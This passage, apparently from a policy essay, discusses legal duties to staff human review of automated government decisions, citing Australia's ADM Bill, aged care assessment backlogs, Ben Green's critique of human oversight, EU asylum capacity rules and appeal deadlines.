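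Independent MP Kate Chaney has proposed a general law on automated decisions. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes mandatory human override for high-risk decisions and a "fast, genuine right to review" across government. She argues that fixing aged care alone leaves other programmes exposed. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports her warning that the government is introducing automated tools to decide eligibility and support in the national disability insurance scheme. The bill would also create a public register of systems and let the Ombudsman audit them, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), which lists it as still before parliament. None of these provisions would require an agency to hire reviewers.

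An override power also needs staff with time to use it. About 113,150 people were waiting for an aged care assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. If considering an override added ten minutes to each of 200,000 assessments a year, roughly the number the department reported for 2024–25, the work would take about 24 full-time assessors. Hiring them is affordable, but without the extra assessors, using the power would make everyone else wait longer.

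### The case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argued that people are generally unable to do the checking these policies expect, so requiring it can do harm by making a flawed system look safe. Officials can adopt a dubious algorithm, promise that a person will watch over it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency went ahead.

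How far this criticism applies depends partly on capacity. Hiring more reviewers will help if they miss errors because they have three minutes per file, but it will achieve little if they miss them because they defer to the software. The patent studies and the research on automation suggest that both problems occur in an overloaded office, so Green is right to demand evidence in advance. That evidence should come from reviewers working at the planned volume.

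Defenders of human review reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish several roles for the person, including giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the people affected and taking responsibility. They argue that lawmakers should specify which role they want the person to play. A claimant whose benefit has stopped also needs someone who can restart it without waiting for a better algorithm.

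This reply is stronger for an appeal than for a check before the decision. A caseworker who watches a stream of computer results is doing the job that Green says people do badly. An official who hears an appeal often has information that the computer never had, such as Ms H's evidence that she had left her job before claiming. But an appeal that takes years, or that excludes new evidence, as South Africa's did, gives no useful remedy. A reviewer also cannot take real responsibility for files she has no time to read.

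### Writing a duty to have enough reviewers

Legislators sometimes do require enough staff, though usually for other bodies. In the introduction to the EU's July amendment, on EUR-Lex, they tell the Commission to give its AI Office "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" so that it can enforce the Act within reasonable timeframes. Such introductory passages guide interpretation but are not binding. This one concerns the regulator, and there is no equivalent for an agency that reviews a million benefit decisions.

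The EU's new asylum rules come much closer, because they set a required capacity and reduce the work when it runs out. Since June 2026, member states have had to maintain enough accommodation and staff to examine a set number of claims at the border at any one time, 30,000 across the Union. A formula based mainly on past irregular arrivals divides the total among countries. A country that reaches its number no longer has to put some groups of applicants through the border procedure. The rules cover first decisions and were written to speed up border processing, so their drafting is a better model than their aim.

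Deadlines are more common. Federal unemployment insurance rules set states a target of deciding at least 60% of first appeals within 30 days and 80% within 45. Michigan built up a backlog of 26,000 appeals while that standard was in force, so a target with weak consequences for missing it did not protect people there. Under Medicaid's stronger rule, people who ask for a hearing before the date the state plans to end their coverage generally keep it until the decision. Delay therefore costs the state money, although it may try to recover that cost if they lose.

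A maximum wait works better if the law also limits the backlog. Suppose the law sets a maximum of 40 working days, and the office of twenty reviewers finishes 120 cases a day. It can meet that deadline only if at most 120 × 40, or 4,800, cases are waiting. If 300 arrive each day, the backlog passes that number after 27 working days. The first person to wait longer than 40 days would get a decision on about day 67, so a regulator who looked only at closed cases would learn of the problem eight weeks after the backlog passed the limit. The law could require the agency to stop issuing new flags as soon as the backlog reached its limit.

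The law would also have to define the published figures. ANAO gives an average wait of 53.5 days for the 113,150 people waiting for an aged care assessment. By Little's law, that implies about 2,100 assessments a day, or more than 770,000 a year, nearly four times the roughly 200,000 the department reported. The average may leave out people still waiting, or the 200,000 may be only part of the total. At 200,000 assessments a year, the last person in the queue would wait about seven months.

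In the EU, a staffing plan before launch could be added to a procedure already in the AI Act. From December 2027, Article 27 will require public bodies to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on people's rights before first using them. The agency must describe the human oversight and the arrangements for complaints in the assessment, and notify the regulator of the results. Adding the expected number of cases, the handling time and the number of reviewers would make the assessment a capacity plan that an auditor could check a year later.

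The plan should include tribunals. British government guidance already requires departments to complete a "justice impact test" when a new policy may add work to the courts, and to agree with the Ministry of Justice how to pay for the extra work. Claimants cannot enforce this guidance. Making it a statutory duty would have given the asylum tribunals a claim on the Home Office's budget before the appeals arrived.

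Agencies would object that they cannot hire people without money from the legislature, and judges are reluctant to order a department to spend money it doesn't have. The Dutch courts issued thousands of deadlines to an office that could not meet them. But a benefits agency usually controls how many cases it starts, as the appeals court pointed out about Medicare's audits. A capacity duty could therefore let the agency decide how many reviewers to have and limit its adverse decisions to the number those reviewers can handle. The duty would need a time-limited exception for emergencies such as a pandemic, when claims rise for reasons outside the agency's control.
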